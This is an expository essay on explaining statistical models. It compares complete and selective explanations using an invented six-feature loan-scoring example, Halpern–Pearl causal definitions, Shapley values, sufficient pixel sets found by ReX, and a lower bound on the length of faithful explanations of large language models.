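# Complete and selective explanations of statistical models

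## What is being explained, and where noise comes in

A statistical model is a rule, fitted to data, that turns inputs into a prediction, a score or a piece of text. Examples range from a credit-scoring formula with six terms to a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. Lenders, hospitals and employers rely on such models, and the people affected often ask for the reasons behind a decision. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to answer them.

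A complete explanation of a decision leaves out no cause, though "complete" needs a more precise definition. A selective explanation names some causes and knowingly leaves out others. Most everyday explanations are selective. A refusal letter might cite only missed payments, although the score behind it depended on much else. One could see such omissions as a defect or as a concession to the reader's patience. A bolder claim is that the selective explanation is better when the underlying process is noisy. Monteiro Paes and co-authors (2024) use "selective explanations" differently, to mean choosing which cases get an explanation that takes more computation.

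The word "decision" needs a broad meaning here. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) uses it for any output of an AI system, so classifying an image counts as a decision, as does refusing a loan.

### A lender with six features

Suppose a lender gives every applicant a score and approves the loan when the score exceeds 0. The average score is 10, and six features move an applicant's score up or down from there. The features are independent, meaning that knowing some of them gives no information about the rest.

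| Feature | Points | Share of applicants | The refused applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −14 or +6 | 30% and 70% | −14 |
| Income | −6 or +6 | half each | −6 |
| Card utilisation (how much of the credit limit is in use) | −5 or +5 | half each | −5 |
| Years at address | −3 or +3 | half each | +3 |
| Length of credit history | −2 or +2 | half each | −2 |
| Recent enquiries (credit checks by other lenders) | −1 or +1 | half each | −1 |

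The applicant in the last column loses 25 points in all. Her score is −15, and the lender refuses her. The numbers are invented, and the rule is much simpler than any a real lender would use. But the table shows the whole computation, so anyone can check a short explanation of the refusal against it and see what the explanation omits.

### What makes an input a cause

Recent enquiries are worth one point either way. The usual starting point for deciding whether they cause anything is manipulation. *Causation and Manipulability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the commonsense idea that if C is genuinely a cause of E, then changing C in the right way should change E. The way we change C matters. A barometer reading goes along with storms because air pressure drives both, but turning the needle by hand brings no storm. The right kind of change is easy to make in a statistical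 model by altering one input, leaving the others alone and running the model again.

Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, define the idea exactly. Let F be the rule that computes Y from the other variables. Then Y depends on X if F(x, z) ≠ F(x′, z) for some setting z of the other variables and some pair of values x and x′ of X. By this test, an input or internal step is a cause of a decision if changing it would change the output in at least one setting of the others. Recent enquiries count as a cause because an applicant with missed payments and a low income, but good marks on the next three features, scores exactly 0 before her enquiries are counted, so the single point for enquiries decides whether she gets the loan.

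A model's internal steps are causes in the same sense. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network as a series of layers, each of which computes its values (its activations) from those of the layer before. To find out whether a layer matters for, say, a language model's refusals to answer, a researcher overwrites the activations there, runs the rest of the computation, and checks whether refusals become more or less frequent. This test is needed because activations can predict refusals without causing them. An earlier layer might be driving both, as air pressure drives both a barometer's needle and a storm. The causal chain is the sequence of steps from input to output, each bringing about the next. In the lender's model the chain is short, with six look-ups, a sum and a comparison with 0.

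An actual cause is a narrower notion that concerns one particular decision. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, a set of variables is an actual cause if changing them would have undone the outcome and the set contains nothing superfluous. The test may hold other variables fixed, but only at their actual values. In one case that Chockler and Halpern consider, two arsonists each drop a match in a forest so dry that one match would burn it down. Removing both matches would have prevented the fire, but removing only one would not, so the pair is the actual cause. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) follows Halpern's convention that a part of a cause is itself a cause, so each match also counts as a cause.

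The two notions give different answers about the refused applicant's years at address. Those years earned her 3 points, and removing the points could never help undo the refusal, so her years at address are not part of its actual cause, though they would change the decision for some other applicant. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) prefers the modified definition on similar grounds, since a variable should not count as a cause only because of circumstances that never arose. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) applies an older, less strict version of the definition to a simple linear model and finds that every feature qualifies as a cause, since for each there is some context in which its value is needed.

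The broad test seems the better starting point for judging completeness, because the narrower one already involves a selection, perhaps a sensible one, before the explainer has chosen anything.

### The model and the world

All of this concerns what causes the model's output, not why people fail to repay loans. A clerk can enter a higher income on the form without changing the applicant's actual income. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, admit that calling an algorithm's inputs the causes of its output may sound trivial, but they think it necessary because readers so easily confuse the inputs with the features of real people and things. They therefore use different symbols for the two.

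The confusion has numerical consequences. Many explanation methods produce attributions, numbers that represent each input's share of the output. A popular kind is the Shapley value, from game theory. To compute it, one reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much the expected output changes with each, and averages these changes over all possible orders. The expected output depends on what one assumes about the inputs that are still unknown. One can draw them from their overall distribution, ignoring what the known inputs suggest about them ("interventional" values), or from their distribution conditional on the known inputs ("observational" values).

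Janzing and colleagues show the difference with a model that outputs its first input and ignores its second. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the output is 1, which is 1/2 above its average. The interventional values assign the whole 1/2 to the first input and nothing to the second. The observational values assign 1/4 to each, which is wrong as a description of the computation because the model never uses the second input.

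A feature that a model doesn't use might still be informative about the data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that interventional and observational Shapley values each have their proper use. In one test, they trained a logistic regression to predict default from the records of LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster than the observational one. In the other test, they took real gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes, chosen randomly from 1,000, plus random noise. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. That suits a biologist choosing genes for further testing, who wants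 every informative gene to get credit, even if a particular fitted model doesn't use it.

The loan test measures only what the model would predict, and it doesn't change anyone's actual chance of repaying. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that the interventional choice takes the model out of the setting in which people use it, which is unhelpful for judging its effects on real populations, and that the choice suits the loan case particularly badly. The objection is partly right, because an applicant who raises her income will probably change her card utilisation as well, while the test changes one number and holds the rest fixed. For the invented lender, the two kinds of Shapley value are the same because its features are independent, and both equal the points in the table. Real lenders' features are not independent, so the two kinds can differ.

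Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a good enough model and a good enough explanation could not close the gap between explaining the model and explaining the world. A model is reliable if its predictions match outcomes, and an explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes. One can check both, and find both perfect, without examining whether the model reaches its predictions in the way the world produces the outcomes. Suppose that losing a job leads people first to miss payments and then to default. A model could predict default well from missed payments, and an explanation could report this faithfully, but forgiving someone a missed payment would not get them their job back. Oh and Jin allow that faithful explanations can suggest hypotheses about the world, provided that theory or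 experiment from outside the model supports them. The argument seems right to me, because neither check takes the structure of the world as an input.

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) describes how applied researchers take statements about how a model maps features to predictions and phrase them as statements about features and real outcomes, usually without marking the change. For example, "Missed payments lowered her score by 14" is true of the lender's model, but the table contains no evidence that missed payments make people default.

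### Four places where noise arises

Noise is variation in the outcome that the recorded inputs do not determine. People use the word for at least four things in connection with models, and an argument about noise and explanation may hold for one but not another.

Noise can come from outcomes in the world. Among a hundred borrowers with identical entries on all six features, some will repay and some will not, because of illnesses, inheritances and other things the lender never recorded. The random term that Chen and colleagues added to their simulated drug response is noise of the same kind. Such noise limits how well any model can predict outcomes, but it does not affect the model's computation. The refused applicant's score is −15 whether or not she would have repaid.

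*The training sample and the random seed.* If the lender had fitted its rule to a different batch of past borrowers, the rule might have deducted 12 points for missed payments instead of 14. Neural networks add another source of variation, since training usually starts from random values and takes the examples in random order. The seed is the number that fixes those random choices. Chance therefore affects which model the lender gets, but once training is over, the weights no longer change and the model's computation on a given applicant is fully determined. The data still allowed other weights. Chen and colleagues remark of their gene data that many different models may represent the same process equally well.

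*Random sampling of the output.* A language model computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and the program around it commonly draws one at random, so the same prompt can yield different texts. The lender in the running example makes no such draw, but it would if its rule turned a score of −15 into, say, a 10% chance of approval and then drew a number. The six features would then determine the 10% chance but not the refusal. Of the four kinds of noise, only this one leaves the output undetermined once the model and its recorded inputs are fixed. Counting the draw as an input makes the output determined again. In the framework of Chockler and Halpern, factors from outside the model make up the "context", and a given context fixes the values of all the other variables. The draw can be part of the context, and "the number came up 0.62" then becomes one of the causes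 of the refusal.

*Estimation error in the explanation method.* Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating every combination of features, and the number of combinations doubles with each added feature. Six features give only 64 combinations, but a thousand genes give far too many to evaluate, so programs often sample some of the combinations and estimate the rest. Two runs can then give different attributions for the same decision, though more computing time reduces this variation. Chen and colleagues repeated their estimate of the observational values 20 times on a small simulated model with three features. The estimates did not vary when the features were independent, and they took longer to settle when the features were more strongly correlated.

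So there is no noise in the computation that produced the refusal, but there is a lot in whether applicants like her default. Anyone who argues that noise favours selective explanations has to say whether they mean explanations of the computation or of the defaults.

### What Miller and Molnar disagree about

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. A main finding was that people "rarely, if ever" expect an explanation to give the actual and complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number, and cognitive biases influence the choice. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg had earlier written in *Explainable AI* (2017) that listeners can usually fill in the rest, though they conceded that some models may be simple enough for selection to have little value.

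It is unclear how far a finding about everyday events applies to models. A list of the causes of a stock-market crash has no natural end. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, point out that people who request explanations of AI are asking for less than a full scientific explanation, at most the causal relations among the variables in a given model. The number of variables is finite, even if it runs to billions, so a complete list is possible in principle.

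In *Human-friendly Explanations*, a chapter on interpretable machine learning, Christoph Molnar builds on Miller's survey and accepts the finding about selection. He advises giving lay readers and people short of time one to three reasons, though he grants that this omits part of the truth. He makes exceptions for people who are debugging a model or who have a legal duty to specify every feature that influenced a decision, because they need what he calls "a complete causal attribution". A lender under such a duty would owe the refused applicant all six lines of the table, including the 3 points that counted in her favour.

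## What makes an explanation complete, and how to measure what a short one omits

An explanation is complete in breadth if it includes every cause acting together at some stage, and complete in depth if it includes every link of the causal chain. The six lines of the lender's table have full breadth at the level of the inputs but almost no depth. They don't explain why missed payments lower the score by 14 points rather than 12. That number came from the fitting procedure and the records of past borrowers, and those records have causes of their own. Another explanation could trace missed payments from the credit file through the look-up and the sum to the comparison with 0, without skipping a link, and still omit income.

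In a neural network, the pixels of an image or the activations of one layer make up an explanation's breadth, and the sequence of layers makes up its depth. A claim of completeness is hard to judge unless we know where the causal chain begins and which causes count at each link. Inside a model, the chain begins at the inputs.

### Whole causes in philosophy

The philosopher John Stuart Mill held, in *A System of Logic*, that the cause of a phenomenon is all of its conditions together. A complete explanation of the refusal by this standard would include all six of the applicant's entries, the average score of 10 and the threshold of 0. The threshold is included because a lender with a threshold of −20 would have approved her.

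Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, added depth to the ideal of a complete explanation by imagining an "ideal text" for each event that happens by chance. It would contain a derivation of the relevant law from theory, the law itself, the facts that bring the case under it, the resulting probability and a note that the event occurred. Railton thought the approach extends easily to events that don't involve chance. Scientists rarely write out such a text. Someone who asks why a Geiger counter is clicking and hears that the rock nearby contains uranium has learned one central feature of a text that would also cover radioactivity, alpha decay and the mechanics of Geiger counters.

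Railton proposed a continuum of explanations with the ideal text at one end, and saw no need for a sharp line between explanations and non-explanations. A statement carries explanatory information to the extent that it would help someone without the ideal text answer questions about that text correctly. Saying that a muon decayed "because it was unstable" ranks low, but above zero, since it rules out a collision with another particle. Saying of a blue lobster that "it's a random mutation, very rare" ranks higher, because it identifies the process and roughly indicates the probability. Textbook accounts in physics and chemistry rank near the top.

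How much information a statement carries is harder to define. Railton admitted that he had no satisfactory account of this, and he did not claim to be using the measure from communication theory. The lender example shows one problem with simply borrowing that measure. The lender refuses 22% of all applicants and 66% of those with missed payments. Uncertainty is greatest at 50%, and 66% is closer to 50% than 22% is. So a person who learns only that an applicant missed payments becomes less sure what the lender decided, despite having learned the most important cause. Uncertainty about the decision is therefore different from uncertainty about the text that explains it.

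Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, quote David Lewis's 1986 thesis that "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history". They object that Lewis gave no formal definition. The thesis is also easy to satisfy, since even a letter that mentions only missed payments counts as an explanation. But under Lewis's thesis, as in Railton's account, a short explanation is part of a longer one, not a failed attempt at it.

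For a statistical model, the longer explanation is available in principle, so researchers can use Railton's test. They could give people the lender's letter, ask whether a higher income alone would have got the applicant her loan, and run the model to check the answers.

### The trace and the sum

The most literal kind of completeness is a full trace of the computation, meaning a record of every step from input to output with the value that each step produced. The lender's trace has only eight steps, and between the form and the refusal it is complete in both breadth and depth. (Researchers apply a related test of completeness to "circuits", the parts of a neural network that they believe produce some behaviour.)

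Even so, the trace of a single run doesn't show what would have happened if the inputs had been different, which most readers want to know. It contains the 14 points that the applicant lost for missed payments but not the 6 points that a clean record would have earned her. To work out those 6 points, a reader needs the rule as well as the trace.

Attributions can be complete in an arithmetical sense, in that they add up to the output as measured from some starting point. For Shapley values, this property is the efficiency axiom. Let v(S) be the expected output when the inputs in the set S have their actual values and the others are still unknown, and let N be the set of all n inputs. The share of input i is a weighted sum over every set S that does not contain i:

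φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The efficiency axiom requires that

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = v(N) − v(∅) = f(x) − E[f(X)]

This holds because revealing the inputs one at a time changes the output in steps, each starting where the previous one ended, so the steps add up to the whole change from the average output to the actual one. This total is the same for every order of inputs, so averaging over the orders preserves it. For the refused applicant, −14 − 6 − 5 + 3 − 2 − 1 = −25, which is the change from 10 to −15.

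Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, has a similar property. It suits models whose output F changes smoothly with the inputs. One picks a baseline input x′, such as a black image, moves in a straight line from there to the actual input x, and adds up how strongly the output responds to each input along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

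The completeness axiom requires that Σᵢ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′). Integrated gradients satisfy it because, by the chain rule, the terms IGᵢ add up to the integral of F's rate of change along the line from x′ to x, which is the total change in F.

Completeness of this kind depends on the baseline. Suppose the inputs are the six point values, so that the score is a plain sum, and the baseline is an applicant with the better value on every feature, who would score 33. The attributions are then −20 for missed payments, −12 for income, −10 for card utilisation, −4 for credit history, −2 for recent enquiries and 0 for years at address. They add up to −48, the difference between the refused applicant's score of −15 and the baseline score of 33, so they are also complete. But years at address no longer contributes, because the refused applicant already has the better value.

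An explanation can also omit features and still have the correct sum. One that lists only missed payments, income and utilisation gives −14 − 6 − 5 = −25, the entire distance from the average, because the other three features cancel out. A better measure of what an explanation omits adds up the sizes of the missing contributions, ignoring their signs. By this measure, the three-feature explanation omits 6 points out of 31, and a letter that mentions only missed payments omits 17.

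The applicant asked about the refusal, not the score, and the attributions account fully for her score of −15 without showing which changes would have reversed the decision. Mill's chapter *Of the Composition of Causes* discusses causes whose joint effect is the sum of their separate effects. For example, if one force pushes a body north and another pushes it east, the body ends up where it would have if the forces had acted one after the other. The lender's score adds up in this way, but the decision doesn't, because it depends on comparing the score with 0. Switching only the applicant's missed payments to the other value raises her score to +5, and she gets the loan. Switching only her income raises the score to −3, and she is still refused, but switching both her income and her utilisation raises it to +7, which is enough for the loan.

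### Sets of inputs that settle the decision

An explanation can also count as complete if the causes it names are enough to determine the decision. A set of inputs is sufficient if holding them at their actual values fixes the decision, whatever values the other inputs take.

The sufficient sets for the refusal depend on how far the score could rise. Switching a feature from the applicant's value to the better one adds 20 points for missed payments, 12 for income, 10 for utilisation, 4 for credit history, 2 for enquiries and none for years at address, a total of 48. Her score is −15, so the refusal is certain only if the features left free can add no more than 15 points. The features in the set must therefore account for at least 33 of the 48. Missed payments and income account for only 32, but adding utilisation is enough.

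Adding credit history or recent enquiries instead would also be enough. Missed payments, utilisation and credit history form a fourth sufficient set, without income. The refusal therefore has four different three-feature explanations, each complete because it guarantees the outcome. Recent enquiries are worth only one point, but they appear in one of these sets because the other two features were one point short of guaranteeing refusal. Being in a sufficient set is therefore poor evidence that a feature matters much.

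It is debatable whether any one of these sets should count as complete when the others exist. Chockler and Halpern discuss an election in which three people may vote for a candidate and one vote is enough to win. Under the definition they defend, each vote alone explains the victory. The version in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* would accept only the three votes together, which Chockler and Halpern find unreasonable. They make the same point about a picture of a cat, which a classifier might recognise from the ears and nose, the tail and hind paws, or the front paws and fur. I think they are right that any one of these pairs explains why the classifier output "cat". But someone who wants to know whether the classifier would still recognise the cat with its head covered needs more than one of them.

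### Nearly sufficient sets

A guarantee is often more than a reader needs. A set S is sufficient with probability δ if

Pr( f(X) = f(x) | X_S = x_S ) ≥ δ

This means that the model makes the same decision in at least a share δ of the cases that match the actual case on the features in S. The goal is to find the smallest set S that reaches the chosen δ. The probabilities for the refused applicant are as follows.

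| Features held at her values | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Missed payments | 21/32 (66%) |
| Missed payments, years at address | 9/16 (56%) |
| Missed payments, utilisation | 14/16 (88%) |
| Missed payments, income | 15/16 (94%) |
| Missed payments, income, utilisation | 100% |

The second row comes from counting combinations of feature values. With missed payments held at −14, the score before adding the other five features is −4. Those five have 32 equally likely combinations, and 21 of them (about 66%) leave the score at 0 or below, so one feature is enough if δ is 0.65. Two are enough if δ is 0.9, and any δ above 15/16 requires three.

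Adding accurate information to an explanation can make it worse at predicting the outcome. When years at address is added to missed payments, the probability of refusal drops from 66% to 56%, because her years at address counted in her favour. The value of a feature also depends on what the explanation already contains. Utilisation adds 22 percentage points if it is added straight after missed payments, but only 6 if income is added before it.

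These figures also depend on the population of applicants. If people with missed payments tended to have low incomes, more than 66% of them would be refused, even though the lender's rule would be the same. A high probability also means little when the outcome is common. The lender approves 78% of applicants, so for an approved applicant the empty set of features is already sufficient with probability 0.78.

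Chockler and Halpern describe a more serious form of this problem in medical imaging. Brain tumours are so rare that a classifier would output "no tumour" for the great majority of scans from the general population, so a single pixel can absurdly count as a very good explanation of that output. They propose calculating the probabilities over patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, and requiring probabilities very close to 1. The explanation then has to cover all the likely sites. If the minimum tumour size is known, the explanation could consist of dark patches spread across the scan, none of which could belong to a tumour, with gaps too small to contain one. Some decisions therefore have no explanation that is both short and sufficient, because ruling something out requires checking everywhere it could be.

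### What the reader already knows

None of this takes account of who is asking. For Halpern and Pearl, an explanation is relative to someone's knowledge. They borrow the example of a Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer after working for years in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows about his job but not about asbestos needs to learn how the fibres are connected with cancer, while someone who already knows the connection needs to learn about the job. The refused applicant already knows that she missed payments, so she mostly needs to learn the rule.

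Halpern and Pearl first define explanation for a reader who knows how the causes work but not all the facts. Let K be the set of contexts that the reader considers possible. Then X = x explains an outcome φ, relative to K, under four conditions:

1. φ holds in every context in K, so the reader takes the outcome as established.
2. Wherever X = x holds in K, it is a cause of φ, though it may contain superfluous parts.
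3. No smaller part of X = x would satisfy the requirement of being a cause.
4. X = x is true in some contexts in K and false in others, so it is possible but not yet known.

A cause is not always an explanation. Suppose that it takes two matches to burn down a forest, that two arsonists each dropped one, and that the reader thinks lightning might have caused the fire. Each match is a cause. But for all the reader knows, only the first arsonist dropped a match and lightning burned the forest down, so the first match alone is not an explanation. Halpern and Pearl say that naming one arsonist would only start a search for her accomplice. The two matches together are an explanation.

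Their definition of a partial explanation grew out of an example about a suntan. Victoria is tanned, and the reader knows that she might have been on holiday in the Canary Islands, that it might have been sunny there, and that she might have visited a tanning salon. Most people would accept the holiday as an explanation. But she might have gone, had overcast skies, and got her tan at the salon. In that case the holiday is not a cause, so it does not qualify as a complete explanation. The complete one is that she went to the Canary Islands and it was sunny.

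The holiday alone is a partial explanation, and its goodness measures how close it comes to a complete explanation, which has a goodness of 1. Let K(X = x, φ) be K without the contexts in which X = x is true but is not a cause of φ. The goodness is Pr( K(X = x, φ) | X = x ). If the reader is 90% sure that it was sunny, given that Victoria went on holiday and came back tanned, the holiday has a goodness of 0.9.

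Sometimes no complete explanation exists. If the reader's causal model leaves the weather and the salon among the unnamed background factors, nothing can be added to the holiday to rule out the troublesome case. Halpern and Pearl then call the tan inexplicable. Naming a background factor can be enough to create an explanation, and they mention the gods that people have invented for this purpose and the names that doctors give to clusters of symptoms. So completeness depends partly on one's vocabulary. The same holds for statistical models. An explainer can describe an image in pixels, patches or objects, and an explanation that is complete in one vocabulary might be impossible to express in another.

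Some explanations have high goodness but are useless. Suppose the reader thinks it barely possible that the forest burned without oxygen, thanks to some other gas. The presence of oxygen then has a goodness close to 1, though it hardly accounts for the fire. Halpern and Pearl therefore define a second measure, explanatory power, as Pr⁻( K(X = x, φ) | X = x ), where Pr⁻ is the reader's probability before learning that φ happened. An arsonist's match has high explanatory power, but oxygen has very low explanatory power because forests full of oxygen seldom burn.

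An earlier measure, by the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, compares explanations by how probable each would make the outcome. A falling barometer would be a powerful explanation of rain by that measure, but Halpern and Pearl's measure gives it zero because the barometer doesn't cause the rain in any context. They concede that more powerful explanations tend to be more detailed and hence less likely to be true, and they offer no way to decide how to weigh power against probability.

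The lender's case shows that this standard of completeness is quite lenient. Suppose an auditor knows the lender's rule and that the lender refused an applicant, but hasn't seen her file. "She had missed payments" meets all four conditions. Missed payments help cause the refusal of every refused applicant who has them, so the explanation's goodness is 1, and the letter with a single reason counts as complete. Its explanatory power is only 66%, since the lender still approves about a third of applicants with missed payments.

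Halpern later added a sufficiency requirement, and Chockler and Halpern use this definition. Setting X to x must now bring about the outcome in every context in K, including those where X actually had some other value. Goodness becomes a pair of numbers (α, β). α is the probability that some part of X = x belongs to an actual cause, given that X = x and the outcome both hold. β is the probability that setting X to x would produce the outcome. If K covers all the lender's applicants, missed payments alone have a goodness of (1, 0.66). Adding income raises β to 0.94, and adding utilisation raises it to 1. These values of β are the probabilities in the table.

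The later definition seems closer to what people mean by a complete explanation. An auditor who is told only that an applicant missed payments, and who knows that a third of such applicants get their loans, has good reason to ask what else counted against this one.

### Finding small sufficient sets

Finding the smallest sufficient set is easy for the lender. One can rank the features by how many points a switch would add, and include them from the top until they account for 33 points. This works because the rule compares a sum with a threshold. In general, one might have to search through all possible sets of inputs, and an image of just 100 pixels has more than 10³⁰ such sets.

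Wäldchen and co-authors (2021) studied classifiers whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1, and asked whether some set of at most k inputs is sufficient with probability δ. They proved that this problem is complete for the class NP^PP, so an efficient method is unlikely to solve it in general. Roughly, one has to search for the right set, and checking even one candidate requires counting a huge number of cases. Accepting a set that is somewhat too large does not help much. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result much better than returning all the inputs. Arenas and co-authors (2022) found that the problem remains hard even for decision trees, which are generally considered easy to interpret.

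These results describe the worst case, and the problem may be easier for real classifiers. Chockler and Halpern expect that complexity will not be an obstacle in practice, because approximate methods come very close to the exact answer for all but very convoluted inputs. This is hard to check for large images, because nobody can compute the exact answer for comparison.

Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, describe one such approximate method, a program called ReX, which needs no access to the inside of the classifier. ReX divides an image at random into four rectangles and masks different combinations of them to see which combinations still get the original label. It gives a rectangle more "responsibility" when fewer others have to be masked before masking that rectangle changes the label. It then divides the promising rectangles into four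 again, and continues until the pieces contain fewer than 10 pixels.

Because the first division affects the result, ReX repeats the procedure from 20 random starting points and averages the responsibilities. It then ranks the pixels and adds them one by one to a masked image until the classifier outputs the original label. The number of classifier runs grows at most linearly with the number of pixels, whereas an exhaustive search would need exponentially many. ReX took about 6 seconds per image in the experiments.

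### A ladybird in less than 1% of its pixels

For a photograph of a ladybird, ReX found a sufficient set that covers less than 1% of the image. In an earlier version of the article, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2025) gave the figure as 0.03%. This is an extreme case. Over four collections of images, the average sufficient set covered about 3% to 4% of the image for two of the classifiers, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, and between 14% and 22% for the third, a vision transformer called ViT. All three classifiers were tested on the same collections, so the size of a sufficient set depends on how the classifier works as well as on what is in the picture.

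"Sufficient" here means that the selected pixels produce the label "ladybird" when a fixed masking value replaces all the others. This is a much weaker condition than producing the label whatever the other pixels are. In the lender example, if we set the contribution of every omitted feature to its average of zero, missed payments alone give a score of 10 − 14 = −4, so one feature is sufficient for the refusal. If we use the better values instead of the averages, a sufficient set needs three features.

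The masking value can even make an explanation empty. Chockler and colleagues note that this happens when the classifier gives a completely masked image the same label as the original. The lender's average score is 10, so every approved applicant would get an empty explanation.

Chockler and Halpern consider the stronger condition by imagining a cat's head pasted onto every other possible image and counting how often the classifier outputs "cat". If the head is small, the classifier might do so only for the original picture, so β would be tiny. A set of pixels can be sufficient against a blank background but rarely sufficient against others. The appropriate background depends on the reader's question, and an explanation that omits 99% of an image should come with a statement of what replaced the rest.

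Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether it is valid to change pixels independently. Chockler and Halpern call independence a simplification that is not true in general, because pixels showing a cat's ear should have a cat's eye below them. Chockler and colleagues reply that it is accurate for images, because covering the ear leaves the pixels of the eye unchanged. The two views are compatible if one distinguishes the model from the world. Ears and eyes go together in cats, but the classifier will process any array of numbers. In an earlier version of their paper, Chockler and colleagues warned that independence fails for data in tables, which would include real loan applications.

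Often, many of the omitted pixels belong to other sufficient sets. ReX found four separate explanations in a picture of a starfish, each enough for the classifier to output "starfish". In a picture of a bus with a person standing in front of it, the rear tyre was sufficient by itself, and so was the front tyre together with a very small piece of the rear one. A reader shown only the rear tyre might well conclude that covering it would change the label, but for some images that conclusion would be wrong.

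Other omitted pixels count against the label. To test a ranking of pixels, Chockler and colleagues add them to a masked image, highest-ranked first, and measure the classifier's confidence at each stage as a proportion of its confidence in the full image. If confidence only rose towards its final value, the average over all stages would be below 1. For ResNet50 on one collection of images, the average was 1.22. At many stages the classifier was more confident about part of the image than about the whole, and the last pixels added lowered its confidence. Similarly, the refused applicant's years at address counted towards approval, and no minimal sufficient set for her refusal includes them.

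## Why complete explanations of large models run so long

The trace of the lender's refusal has eight steps. A language model writes its text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight (an adjustable number in the model). A model with 7 billion weights therefore does about 14 billion operations per token. If writing down each operation took only one word, a person reading 238 words a minute without stopping would need about 112 years to read the trace of one token, and over 22,000 years to read the trace of a 200-token answer.

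Suzuki and Wang (2026) cite that reading speed in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* and make a similar calculation for the weights themselves. A model with 7 billion weights, which they regard as extremely small for 2026, takes up 56 billion bits at 8 bits per weight. Someone reading around the clock gets through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the weights would take 14 years. By comparison, the record for memorising digits of pi is 70,000 digits, or at most 233,000 bits. The developers of open models such as Llama and Qwen publish their weights, and Suzuki and Wang count the weights and the code together as a complete explanation, though nobody could read it.

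These numbers don't show that a complete explanation of a large model has to be long. A computer running the lender's rule also goes through a great many electronic steps, but a refusal letter doesn't need to include them because eight higher-level steps give the same decision. The billions of operations in a language model might also have a short equivalent that nobody has found yet. Ruling that out requires showing that every possible explanation must be long.

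### A lower limit on faithful explanations

Suzuki and Wang prove such a limit for any model that takes an input x and assigns a probability Q(y|x) to each output y. The limit relates three quantities.

Log perplexity, −log Q(y|x), measures performance. It is low when the model gave the correct output a high probability. An output with a probability of 1/1024 has a log perplexity of 10 bits. Researchers often divide it by the length of the output, but Suzuki and Wang don't, so a long text can have a high log perplexity even under a good model.

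An explanation eₓ for the input x is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the model's probability for every possible output, to any desired precision. Its length |eₓ| is the number of characters it contains, and L is the largest number of bits that a character needs, which is 7 for plain English text.

The conditional Kolmogorov complexity C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a one-line loop prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record.

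Averaged over the inputs and correct outputs that occur in the model's environment, the result is

E[−log Q(Y|X)] + E[ L|e_X| + 2 log(L|e_X| + 1) ] ≥ E[C(Y|X)] + c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model, the input or the output. If we ignore the constant and the small logarithmic term, log perplexity plus the length of the explanation cannot be less than the complexity of the outputs.

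The proof turns the explanation into a program that prints y. The program uses eₓ to calculate the probabilities of the possible outputs and lays them end to end between 0 and 1, so that each output gets an interval as wide as its probability. Any number inside the interval for y identifies y, and the wider the interval, the fewer digits are needed to specify one. About −log Q(y|x) digits are enough. The explanation, this number and some fixed decoding instructions together print y, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest program that prints y. The logarithmic term accounts for the extra length needed to mark where the explanation ends.

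Two cases show how the trade-off works. In the first, the correct output is a new record of 1,000 fair coin tosses each time. In the second, it is always the same string of 1,000 zeros and ones, which has no pattern, so no program much shorter than the string can print it. The complexity is about 1,000 bits in both cases. The figures below leave out constants and small terms.

| Correct output | What the model does | Log perplexity | Minimum length of a faithful explanation |
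|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh coin tosses | Gives all strings equal probability | 1,000 bits | Close to 0 |
| One fixed string | Gives all strings equal probability | 1,000 bits | Close to 0 |
| One fixed string | Gets the first 600 digits right and guesses the rest | 400 bits | 600 bits |
| One fixed string | Always outputs the string | 0 bits | 1,000 bits |

The best model of fair coin tosses gives every string the same probability, and that statement explains the model completely. If a model instead learns a fixed string, a complete explanation has to include every digit it has learned. The length of a faithful explanation therefore depends on how much fixed detail the model has learned, not on how random the correct outputs are.

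Suzuki and Wang make the same point with entropy, the average uncertainty about the output for someone who knows the input and the true probabilities. The entropy is 1,000 bits for the coin tosses and zero for the fixed string. Expected log perplexity is never lower than the entropy, so an inequality with entropy on the right-hand side would hold even for an explanation of zero length. The theorem therefore matters only when outputs are complicated but not random.

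A model can have a short explanation even when its environment is complicated. Suzuki and Wang construct true probabilities that differ from a simple set only very slightly, on two outputs, one of them extremely complex. An exact description of the true probabilities has to be long, but a model that ignores the difference still performs almost perfectly and has a short explanation.

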